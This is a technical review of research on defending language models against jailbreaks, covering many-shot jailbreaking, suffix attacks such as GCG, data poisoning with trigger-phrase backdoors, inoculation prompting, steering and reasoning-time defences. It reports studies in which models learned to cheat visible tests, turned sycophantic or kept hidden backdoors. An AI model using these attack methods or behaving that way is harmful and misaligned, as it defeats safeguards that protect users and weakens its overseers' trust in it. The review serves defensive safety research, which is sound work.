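Developers often have training data that teaches something useful along with something they don't want. They can ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, then drop the request when the model is in use. Two papers introduced this technique under the name inoculation prompting in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capitals. Normally the model learns to do both. When every training example had a system prompt saying that the assistant always speaks Spanish, the fine-tuned model, tested without that prompt, answered in English but still often used capitals.

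Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. On three datasets, adding to the training data a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced the unrelated misbehaviour, although the models still learned the narrow fault.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. The arithmetic of the loss supports this, because the gradient on a target token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the prompt raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Prompts of similar length that didn't describe the behaviour had little effect, as expected under this explanation.

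Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found the same effect in four other settings. In one, they trained a model on programs that cheat by passing only the visible test. When the training prompts asked for cheating, the model wrote more correct programs afterwards. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. But the method can be fragile. In a test on flattery, changing "behave" to "respond" in one instruction removed most of the benefit.

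Inoculated models can also still misbehave. Tan and colleagues found that several system prompts, including some they hadn't used in training, could still bring out broad misalignment in these models. The model has partly learned when to misbehave, as a backdoored model does, so an attacker who controls the prompt can search for prompts that trigger the misbehaviour.

#### Doing it with a vector

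In preventative steering, the developer adds a persona vector (a difference-in-means steering vector for a character trait) to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The vector supplies the trait during training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this means the model does not have to shift towards the trait to fit the data. As a simplified example, suppose fitting the data requires a trait level of 5 and the model starts at 1. Without steering, the weights have to supply the other 4. If the vector supplies 3, the weights learn only 1, and removing the vector leaves the model at 2.

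Earlier tests of the method measured general ability but not refusal. Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested refusal in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026). They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches either hallucination (making things up) or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with vectors at strengths from 0 to 3. The table compares attack success on HarmBench at strengths 0 and 3 and gives the trait level at strength 3. Without steering, trait levels were 89% to 100%.

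| Model | Hallucination: attack success | Trait left | Sycophancy: attack success | Trait left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

The hallucination vector did far more to preserve refusal than to prevent hallucination. Tang and colleagues point out that the hallucination data had probably destroyed much of the models' refusal, so the vector may mostly have been preventing that damage. This would make sense if the vector also pushes against refusal. Adding it during training would then cause both hallucination and a loss of refusal, so the weights would learn less of each.

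With sycophancy, the two safety tests gave conflicting results. On Qwen2.5 14B, the HarmBench rate didn't change, but the share of XSTest's unsafe requests that the model answered rose from 42% to 59%. On Llama, the HarmBench result worsened and the XSTest result improved slightly. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points within any series of strengths, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these changes.

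Each figure comes from a single training run, which makes the small sycophancy changes hard to trust. The falls on the hallucination data are much too large to be noise, but Tang and colleagues used only XSTest's unsafe requests, so some of the improvement could be over-refusal.

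## One account of examples, steering and fine-tuning

If example dialogues, steering vectors and fine-tuning all change one underlying quantity, a provider could calculate how much steering offsets a given number of harmful examples. A simple formula now does this well for examples and steering on yes-or-no questions about personality. It fits fine-tuning less well, and it was not tested on refusal of harmful requests.

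### Examples as evidence, steering as a new starting point

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference, as the earlier mixture theorem does: each example is evidence about which behaviour should come next. Let c be a behaviour, such as answering like a psychopath, and c′ its absence. For a prompt x, Bayes' rule gives

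log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, b, which apply before any examples. The second is the evidence in the prompt.

If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Bigelow and colleagues assume diminishing returns instead, because the negative log-likelihood (NLL) in many-shot prompts follows a power law. They take the nth example's NLL to lie A·n^(−α) above its floor, with α between 0 and 1, and add up these amounts:

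A·1^(−α) + A·2^(−α) + … + A·N^(−α) ≈ γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1 − α)

Steering adds m·d to the activations v, where d is the steering vector and m its strength. The derivation assumes that the log-odds of the behaviour are a linear function of the activations, w·v plus a constant, and that w points along d, so w = kd. Steering then changes the log-odds by w·(m·d) = k‖d‖²m, whatever the prompt contains. Writing a for k‖d‖² gives the full formula:

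log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- m is the steering strength, which is negative when the vector pushes away from the behaviour.
- a is the change in log-odds per unit of strength.
- b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples.
- N is the number of examples that show the behaviour.
- γ sets how much evidence the examples supply.
- α sets how quickly returns diminish. If α is 0, every example counts equally, as in the earlier counting model.

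The probability of the behaviour is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). This is the standard form; the paper's own equations reverse the sign partway through.

The argument for the evidence term is not rigorous. It starts from an NLL that follows a power law, but the NLL in the final formula shrinks in proportion to e^(−γN^(1−α)) for large N, which is eventually much faster than any power law. The term is better treated as an empirical fit. Calling steering a change of prior is also an interpretation, since a vector that supplied a fixed amount of evidence would give the same formula.

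### The crossover point

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. As long as a·m + b is negative, this happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose γ = 1, α = 0.5 and b = −6. The probability of the behaviour is then 0.25% without examples and reaches 50% at 6² = 36 examples. The table shows what different defences would do.

| Defence | Change to the formula | Crossover |
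|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36 examples |
| Mild steering | a·m = −2 | 64 |
| Stronger steering | a·m = −6 | 144 |
| Half the evidence per example | γ = 0.5 | 144 |
| Faster diminishing returns | α = 0.75 | 1,296 |
| No evidence from examples | γ = 0 | Never |

Steering subtracts the same amount however long the prompt is, while the evidence keeps growing, so a long enough prompt always overcomes it. A million-token window holds about 2,900 examples of average length. To remain effective over that many examples, steering would have to shift the log-odds by about −48, which means dividing the odds by roughly 10²¹. Cutting γ to 0.11 would have the same effect. Any γ above zero also only delays the crossover, but a large enough cut delays it past the end of a finite window.

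The switch can be abrupt. Without a defence, the probability here is 5% at 9 examples, 27% at 25, 73% at 49 and 95% at 81. A developer who tested the model with ten examples would see little sign of a problem, so Bigelow and colleagues think predicting the crossover could be useful for safety.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that models normally avoid: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a particular statement. The answer that matched the persona was "no" for half of the questions, so a model could not match the persona just by answering "yes" every time.

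For each model and persona, they measured the probability of a matching answer at every combination of 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, and 29 steering strengths. They averaged each of these 725 measurements over 100 random sets of examples and fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α. To check the fit, they repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths and predicted the missing results. The table gives the correlations between the predictions and the measurements.

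| Model | Probabilities at held-out strengths | Crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. It was 0.87 for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science.

This is good evidence that the effects of examples and steering add up on the log-odds scale. It is weaker evidence about long prompts, because the researchers held out steering strengths rather than numbers of examples. The fit shows that the formula can fill in results for a missing steering strength, but not that measurements at up to 50 examples would predict a model's behaviour at 500. The probabilities also run from near 0 to near 1, with long flat stretches, so many S-shaped curves would correlate highly with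 them.

Other formulas fit about as well. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a different Bayesian curve and compared it with a power law, a modified power law and a logistic curve on seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Most differences in fit were not statistically significant. Their curve assumes that the log-odds rise by the same amount with every example, whereas Bigelow and colleagues assume diminishing returns. Both fit their data, so a good fit alone doesn't show how evidence accumulates. Arora and colleagues say they have not shown that language models are Bayesian.

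Their Bayesian curve did forecast more accurately. On small models trained on artificial data, they fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The Bayesian curve's average error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve. Nobody has shown the same advantage for jailbreaks of commercial models.

### Where fine-tuning fits

Fine-tuning could change the starting point b, the evidence constants γ and α, or all three. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction training, which includes safety training. They found that training had lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. In the formula, training had mostly lowered b. Anil and colleagues had seen the same effect as a higher intercept with an unchanged slope.

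Training can also reduce the effect of each example, as it did when Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the slope in the same Llama model. The effect of fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on the training data. Training on ordinary refusals mainly moves the starting point, while training on examples of resisting a harmful pattern can weaken the pattern's influence on the model.

There is also a direct comparison of fine-tuning with steering. A typical layer multiplies an incoming vector h by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector u. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write both techniques as changes to this step:

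h′ = (W + ΔW)h + u + m·v

Steering adds the same vector m·v to every input, while fine-tuning adds ΔW·h, which varies with the input. The researchers trained both kinds of change on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, then scaled them up and down. They measured the model's preference for a trait as the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an answer opposed to the trait minus the NLL of an answer that shows it. For both techniques, preference rose linearly at small strengths and then levelled off, while the model's ability to write coherent, relevant answers fell.

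The similar curves support putting fine-tuning and steering on one log-odds scale, but they don't show that the two are interchangeable. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) prove that small changes of the two kinds have closely related effects, but that each can do things the other can't. For example, in a block that outputs x + W·F(x), where F(x) is an intermediate result, fine-tuning W changes only the second term, while steering the output changes both terms together. The steering they trained came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, but the shift it applied depended on the input, unlike that of a fixed refusal vector.

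### Examples as temporary changes to the weights

A rival account treats in-context learning as a hidden form of fine-tuning. Its best-known result comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They considered linear regression, where a model has to predict y from x after seeing N pairs. One step of ordinary training on the squared error would change the regression weights by

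ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

where η is the step size. They proved that suitable weights make a single attention layer produce exactly the prediction that this step would give. When they trained such layers on regression problems, the layers arrived at equivalent weights. The proof requires linear attention, which omits a function (softmax) that standard attention uses, and von Oswald and colleagues expected it to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

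Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved something much more general. Let A(x) be an attention layer's output for the token x alone, and A(C, x) its output when the context C comes first. The next layer multiplies this output by W. Now change W by

ΔW = W[A(C, x) − A(x)]A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives W[A(C, x) − A(x)], so (W + ΔW)A(x) equals W·A(C, x). The changed weights without the context give exactly the same result as the original weights with it. This holds for standard attention. A longer version covers stacks of layers and treats the context as a change of weights plus an added vector that resembles a steering vector, so examples, steering and weight changes all appear in one equation.

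The equation is true of any network, even an untrained one with random weights, so it can't show that a prompt teaches a model anything. Dherin and colleagues also describe the changes as steps of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, but they acknowledge that any series of changes can be written this way with a suitably chosen loss. They recover a real training objective only for linear attention with specially chosen weights. In small transformers trained on linear regression, however, the implied changes pointed in much the same direction as those of real fine-tuning.

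ΔW also depends on x, so it has to be recalculated for every new token, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every input. Dherin and colleagues conclude that a single fixed change can't in general reproduce a context's effect exactly, although in a one-layer regression model they found one that came close.

Shen and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that real language models learn from prompts by gradient descent. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would make some weight matrices more than 99.99% zeros, but LLaMA's actual matrices contain far fewer near-zero values. Fine-tuning also needed more data than prompting. LLaMA sorted news stories by topic with 42% accuracy after fine-tuning on eight examples and 69% after 512, but it reached about 69% with far fewer examples in the prompt. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence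 Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a faster method than gradient descent even for linear regression.

The usual explanation of the SafeEnd defence relies on this account, so it has the same problems. The Bayesian formula is more useful to a defender because it makes testable predictions.

### The same probability can hide different states

If examples and steering change the same quantity, then two prompts that make a behaviour equally likely should lead the model to respond the same way to whatever comes next. Li, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), using coin tosses and open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave a model either a written record of 64 tosses or a summary of how many came up heads, which an ideal reasoner would treat as the same evidence.

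For six of the models, the researchers picked cases where the record and the summary led to nearly the same estimate, then added 16 new tosses. In four models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In a fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. Only the sixth treated the two alike, and it stopped doing so when the researchers changed the question. Larger models did no better. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote out the counts, and the difference almost disappeared.

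Steering gave mixed results. A vector applied throughout acted as a constant offset that new evidence did not remove, as Bigelow and colleagues' formula requires. The researchers also added the vector only once, to the activations at the end of the record. In two models with 8 billion parameters, this changed the prediction at first, but 16 new tosses removed most of the effect. In Qwen3.8-27B, the effect lasted about as well as that of real tosses.

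A coin-toss estimate is very different from refusal, but the result suggests that developers could test a defence by adding harmful examples and counting how many it takes for the defence to fail. Two defences might both limit harmful replies to 0.25% on plain requests, yet one could fail after 36 harmful examples and the other after 144, as in the table above where γ is 1 or 0.5. Measuring refusal only on plain requests would miss this difference.

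### What neither account explains

The Bayesian formula includes the number of examples but not their order. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over random sets of examples, so order effects would have cancelled out. But order made a large difference to compliance in Dai and Patel's experiment. The gradient-descent account doesn't explain order effects any better. Shen and colleagues found that reordering examples changed LLaMA's predictions significantly more when the examples were in the prompt than when the model was trained on them one at a time, even though such training also depends on order.

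The formula fails when steering is too strong. In Llama 3.1 8B, its predictions held for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond those ranges, the probability of a matching answer moved towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. A provider that kept strengthening the steering against psychopathic answers would eventually get them half the time. A steering effect of −48, as in the earlier calculation, is therefore probably unattainable.

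Xu and colleagues suggest that strong steering moves activations out of the region that training covered, so later layers can no longer process them properly. This would also explain why *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found less fluent writing and poorer instruction following at high steering strengths. The suggestion is a reasonable extension of the Bayesian account, but it makes a model's behaviour depend on a second quantity besides log-odds.

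Some models barely respond to steering. Bigelow and colleagues saw no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model. They suggest that the model may represent the personas non-linearly or not at all, or that their method may have produced poor vectors. Any of these could explain the result, so a failure to respond to steering hardly tests the theory. Even in the models that did respond, steering worked well in only one or a few layers.

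The formula also assumes that a behaviour is either present or absent. Bigelow and colleagues tried one task with three possible answers, in which the examples scrambled the labels for positive, neutral and negative news. The correlation was 0.96, but they still measured only whether the model followed the scrambled labels. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gives each of several competing hypotheses its own constants and crossover point, and assumes that more complex hypotheses start with lower odds. It applies this to learning the structure of graphs, not to refusal.

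Replies to harmful requests vary in more than one way. A model may refuse outright, give a vague answer, or copy the format of the harmful examples while still refusing, as Llama did in Dai and Patel's experiment. Steering one behaviour can also change others. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a vector for sadness changed how strongly the model associated a story with anger, although the derivation of the a·m term assumes that such directions are independent. A provider could fit the formula to its model's refusals and find the crossover point, but would still have to check separately how steering affected the model's other behaviour.

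## Attack and defence as models and compute grow

A crossover point calculated for one model applies to a fixed setup, but both sides can usually use more compute. An attacker can search longer for a suffix, while a provider can train on more attacks, build a larger model or give it more time to reason. Which side gains depends on how quickly each side's results improve with added compute.

### The balance as a question of scale

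Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance between attack and defence may change as budgets grow. Studies of war often express this balance as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack for every dollar of defence. But even if $3 million of attack just offsets $1 million of defence, $6 million may not offset $2 million.

They write F(A, D) for the success an attacker can expect after spending A against a defender who has spent D. For a chosen level of success S*, the balance is

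R(D) = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

A higher R means an easier attack. If R rises as D grows, extra spending favours the attacker, and if R falls, it favours the defender.

One of their examples is the search for flaws in software. A program has N flaws, and each side finds them at random, one per unit of effort, until none are left. The attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If the attacker has found A flaws and the defender has found D, the expected number of usable flaws is A(N − D)/N. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws when each side has found one, 2.5 when each has found five, 0.9 again at nine and none at ten. Growth in both sides' effort helps the attacker at first and then the defender, because the defender eventually finds every flaw.

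The idea that defence later catches up applies poorly to jailbreaks. There are far too many possible prompts for a provider to find the dangerous ones one by one, so it can catch up only if training on some attacks also protects against others.

### Attack compute against training compute

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured this balance in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They turned most of the models into two-label classifiers. The six classification tasks were spotting spam, judging film reviews, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match and comparing the lengths of two words. In a seventh task, Qwen's chat models had to refuse harmful requests.

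All three attacks add text to the input. One tries random tokens, another is GCG, and the third, BEAST, builds a suffix token by token while keeping the best candidates. On the classification tasks, the attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies after the attack.

#### Size without adversarial training

Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. GCG changed the smallest Pythia model's classification of almost all film reviews, but changed the largest model's classification of under 20%. But a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack on spam than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on word length.

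Qwen's chat models became more robust with size. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, because they found that larger models learn more from each training example. But Zaremba and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which models with more pretraining compute did worse on jailbreak tests.

Spending by the attacker had a more regular effect. If κ is the attacker's compute and ρ the success rate, the results roughly followed

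log₁₀[ρ/(1 − ρ)] = a·log₁₀κ + b

When success is rare, this is close to a power law, ρ ≈ 10ᵇκᵃ. With a = 1, for example, doubling the compute raises a 0.1% success rate to 0.2%.

#### What the slope means

The researchers then trained the classifiers on attacks. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked inputs to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 inputs drawn from the pool and the ordinary data. Five rounds cut GCG's success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute overall because each round used more of it.

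For the main comparison, they calculated how much compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate and plotted it against the compute spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

A = k·Dˢ

where k sets the height of the line. At a slope of 1, the attacker has to double its spending whenever the defender does. At an illustrative slope of 0.5, a defender who quadruples spending forces the attacker only to double it, because 4^0.5 = 2. A hundredfold increase in defence requires a tenfold increase in attack. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, R = D^(1−s)/k, which rises with D whenever s is below 1.

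The slope was below 1 at every model size studied, so attackers had the advantage in this sense. The attack figure is the compute used to attack one input, while the defence figure is the compute used for training, which happens once and covers every input the model will ever receive. The slope therefore doesn't show whether attack or defence takes more compute in total.

The attackers' advantage also shrank as the models grew, because the lines for larger models lay further up and to the left. These invented numbers, calculated with a slope of 0.5 throughout, show how both findings can be true.

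| | Defence compute | Attack compute needed | Attack ÷ defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (k = 1) | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Small model, four times the training | 400 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Larger model (k = 8), same training | 400 | 160 | 0.40 |

Training the small model for longer leaves the defender relatively worse off, but moving to the larger model more than makes up for it.

#### How far the trend can be stretched

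Howe and colleagues suggest that, if the trend continues, large enough models with adversarial training could take more compute to attack than to defend. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. The largest adversarially trained models had 11.6 billion parameters in one family and 7 billion in the other. The largest Pythia models went through only five rounds of adversarial training, compared with 60 for the smallest, so their trend lines are based on few measurements.

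The defence budget also leaves out the compute needed to pretrain and run a larger model. This omission matters if a developer builds the larger model for safety, but not if they wanted it anyway. Howe and colleagues point out that a more capable model is also a more attractive target.

Transferring protection to new attacks is a bigger problem. Models of all sizes trained against GCG were also protected against BEAST, a weaker attack. When the researchers moved the attack text from the end of the input to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected, although they ran this compute-intensive test only once. The slope was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

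Howe and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers but no chat models, so their slopes apply most directly to the safety classifiers that providers run alongside their models. Adversarial training usually left a spam filter's accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged or better, but a spam filter only has to choose between two answers. A chat model can comply with a request in countless ways, and training it to resist attacks may make it refuse harmless requests. They also note that searching for attacks in a model's activations, as latent adversarial training does, takes less compute than GCG and might improve the defender's slope.

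### Training on short suffixes to stop long ones

Attackers can also make their text longer. Training on equally long text is slow, because the provider has to optimise a long suffix for each training example. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on suffixes of a length proportional to √M is enough to resist a suffix of M tokens.

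Their theorem concerns a much simpler system, a single layer of linear attention that learns linear regression from N example pairs. An attacker adds M more pairs and shifts each of their inputs by a limited distance to make the model's next prediction as wrong as possible. If training used M_train of these pairs and the test uses M_test, the expected error is at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N²·M_test²/M_train⁴)

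where d is the number of values in each input and O(…) hides constant factors. The last term equals N²(√M_test/M_train)⁴, so it stays the same if M_train grows with the square root of M_test. If the attack becomes four times as long, the training attack needs to be only twice as long.

The theorem puts an upper limit on the error but doesn't give its actual size. It also assumes that the number of added pairs grows no faster than the length of the original prompt, and that training minimises an upper limit on the attacker's damage instead of the damage itself.

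The researchers tested the idea on Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained each model against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every setting. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

Across the different lengths, GCG's success rate correlated strongly (above 0.7) with √M_test/M_train in all five models. This confirms that longer attacks succeed more often and that training on longer suffixes makes attacks succeed less often. It is weak evidence for the square root, because M_test/M_train would also rise with attack length and fall with training length.

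The pattern was less consistent for attacks not used in training. On Llama 3, the success rates of two other suffix attacks, BEAST and GCQ, did not correlate significantly with the ratio, although training still kept them at or below 50%. For two more attacks, the correlation mostly disappeared because training had stopped nearly every attempt. PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, succeeded against Vicuna 84% of the time before training. Training on five-token suffixes cut this to 53%, and training on 50-token suffixes gave no further reduction, at 55%.

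#### Why this does not cover many-shot prompts

The square-root rule does not clearly extend to a defence against many-shot jailbreaking, even though a many-shot dialogue is also long text supplied by an attacker. A suffix works because a search has chosen each of its tokens, while a many-shot prompt works by repeating a pattern. The theorem assumes that the attacker shifts the inputs and leaves the labels alone, but many-shot jailbreaking depends on what the example replies contain. An attacker who fills a million-token window around a one-line request also breaks the theorem's assumption about prompt length.

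The direct evidence is also discouraging. When Anil and colleagues trained a model on up to ten examples, the slope barely changed in tests with up to 30. Read literally, the rule predicted that this training would give enough protection, since the square root of 30 is only about 5.5.

### Spending compute on reasoning

A provider can also use more compute when the model answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before replying, and Zaremba and colleagues varied how much of this reasoning OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did. The researchers did not train the models against the attacks they tested.

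Their clearest many-shot results come from arithmetic. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two markers, and the attacker filled that space with examples of wrong answers, such as 42 for every question. Longer attacks worked better, but for any fixed length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at the lowest level of reasoning, apparently because the model couldn't work out the pattern. With more reasoning, it succeeded more often, then failed again.

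These results don't carry over to harmful requests. Many-shot prompts obtained harmful answers less than 5% of the time, which left little room for improvement. With the requests in the past tense, the rate reached 25% in some conditions, and more reasoning did not clearly lower it. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity, because a general account of how people once committed an offence may not break any rule.

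The arithmetic prompt also differed in that it specified exactly which text to distrust. Reasoning gives a model more chances to apply such a rule, but the fake dialogue in an ordinary jailbreak isn't labelled. Still, more reasoning helped against a collection of 35 published jailbreaks, so the benefit is not confined to arithmetic.

#### Replies from open models

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on 12 open reasoning models, with limits of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. As the limit rose, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every limit. The prompts in the injection tests, like the arithmetic ones, told the model not to follow instructions in the data, which again suggests that reasoning helps most when there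 is a clear rule to apply.

They also found that long reasoning can be a liability if an attacker can read it. Suppose each reasoning token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, whatever came before. The chance that L tokens reveal something is then at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, the share of harmful requests for which the reasoning itself stayed safe fell by 20% to 40% as the limit rose. Providers can hide the reasoning, but Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which participants extracted it from both o1 models.

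Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't help if the model can use tools while it reasons. In a simulation of this setup, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls every time with 100 reasoning tokens but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. The models had no real tools, so the size of the effect in a working agent is uncertain.

Unusually long reasoning can also be a sign that an attack is succeeding. Zaremba and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of attempts with the longest reasoning than on typical ones, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that one 32-billion-parameter model refused less reliably when a prompt encouraged it to reason for longer than usual. Attackers can also try to make a model reason less. A prompt written to do this worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. A provider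 could watch for unusually short reasoning to detect such attacks.

Stronger attacks reduce the benefit further. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied models that read images, where an attacker can make tiny changes to the pixels. They point out that the highest level of reasoning lowered the success rate of Zaremba and colleagues' image attacks only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps only if the model can still follow instructions under attack, which depends on its training.

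To test this, they added an instruction to ignore text in the image and measured the attacker's loss, where a higher number means a harder attack. After 100 attack steps, the loss for a model with extensive adversarial training was 21.2 with the instruction and 13.5 without it. For a model with no adversarial training, the loss was 2.9 with the instruction and 6.4 without it. Training and reasoning may therefore work better together than either alone, although these experiments used altered images rather than written jailbreaks.

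*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* found that more reasoning led models to refuse more often when a long prompt hid a harmful purpose, but it did not stop all unsafe replies. Longer reasoning also makes every request slower and more expensive, including harmless ones, whereas adversarial training is paid for once.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Bigger models need more training data, and some of it comes from websites that the public can edit. In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants documents in that data to give the model a backdoor. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

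Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as models grow. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and, in the standard runs, about 20 tokens of data per parameter. Some training documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

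Larger models learn more from each example, which might have offset the dilution by clean data. But Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered far more than their share of the data. Dilution therefore seems to give little protection even when the model stays the same size.

This favours the attacker as training sets grow, because the attacker's effort stays about the same while a developer has to find the same 250 documents in a much larger collection. The advantage can fade with further training on clean data, which slowly weakened a second backdoor, one that made the model switch from English to German.

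Producing gibberish is very different from complying with harmful requests, so the researchers also tested a backdoor in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding more ordinary data made little difference. The researchers ran some of the same tests on GPT-3.5.

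The fine-tuning result is about dataset size, not model size. Souly and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples. This would make larger models easier to corrupt by fine-tuning, but Souly and colleagues did not test it. Hossain and colleagues' tampering tests at least give no reason to expect larger models to be safer.

A constant number of examples could also be enough for a defender. The backdoor defence described earlier needed only 11 refusals with a secret trigger. If defensive triggers behave like harmful ones, a provider might not need many more refusals when a customer uploads a much larger dataset. This is a guess, because Souly and colleagues tested only harmful triggers.

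### When the attacker is also a model

In automated red-teaming, one model searches for prompts that make another's safeguards fail. Progress in AI improves both the attacker and the target, so the outcome depends on the gap between their abilities.

Zaremba and colleagues had a smaller reasoning model attack a target model, giving it up to 25 attempts per goal and telling it how the target responded each time. The attacker succeeded less often on arithmetic as the target reasoned more, but on harmful requests it succeeded within a few attempts however much the target reasoned. It usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, and the judge counted the resulting answers as harmful even when they may have been acceptable. A weaker attacker can evidently succeed where the rules are vague, though these figures probably overstate the harm.

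The study varied how long the target reasoned but not how capable the attacker was. Howe and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which larger models were somewhat harder to red-team, but that study covered only three sizes. Researchers would have to pair attackers and targets of many different abilities to measure the effect of the gap between them.

Human testers are a useful comparison because their ability does not rise with each new model. Forty of them attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts.

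If models keep improving, a fixed group of human testers will probably find them harder to break, but an attacker with an equally advanced model may not. A provider that relies on human testers could therefore see its test results improve while its exposure to attack stays the same. It also needs to test with the strongest attacking model an outsider could obtain.

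## Why the same tool can be worth more to one side

Attackers and defenders can use the same method with equal skill and still get very different value from it, because they differ in what they control, whether they act last, how many attempts they get and how serious a mistake is for them.

### What each side controls

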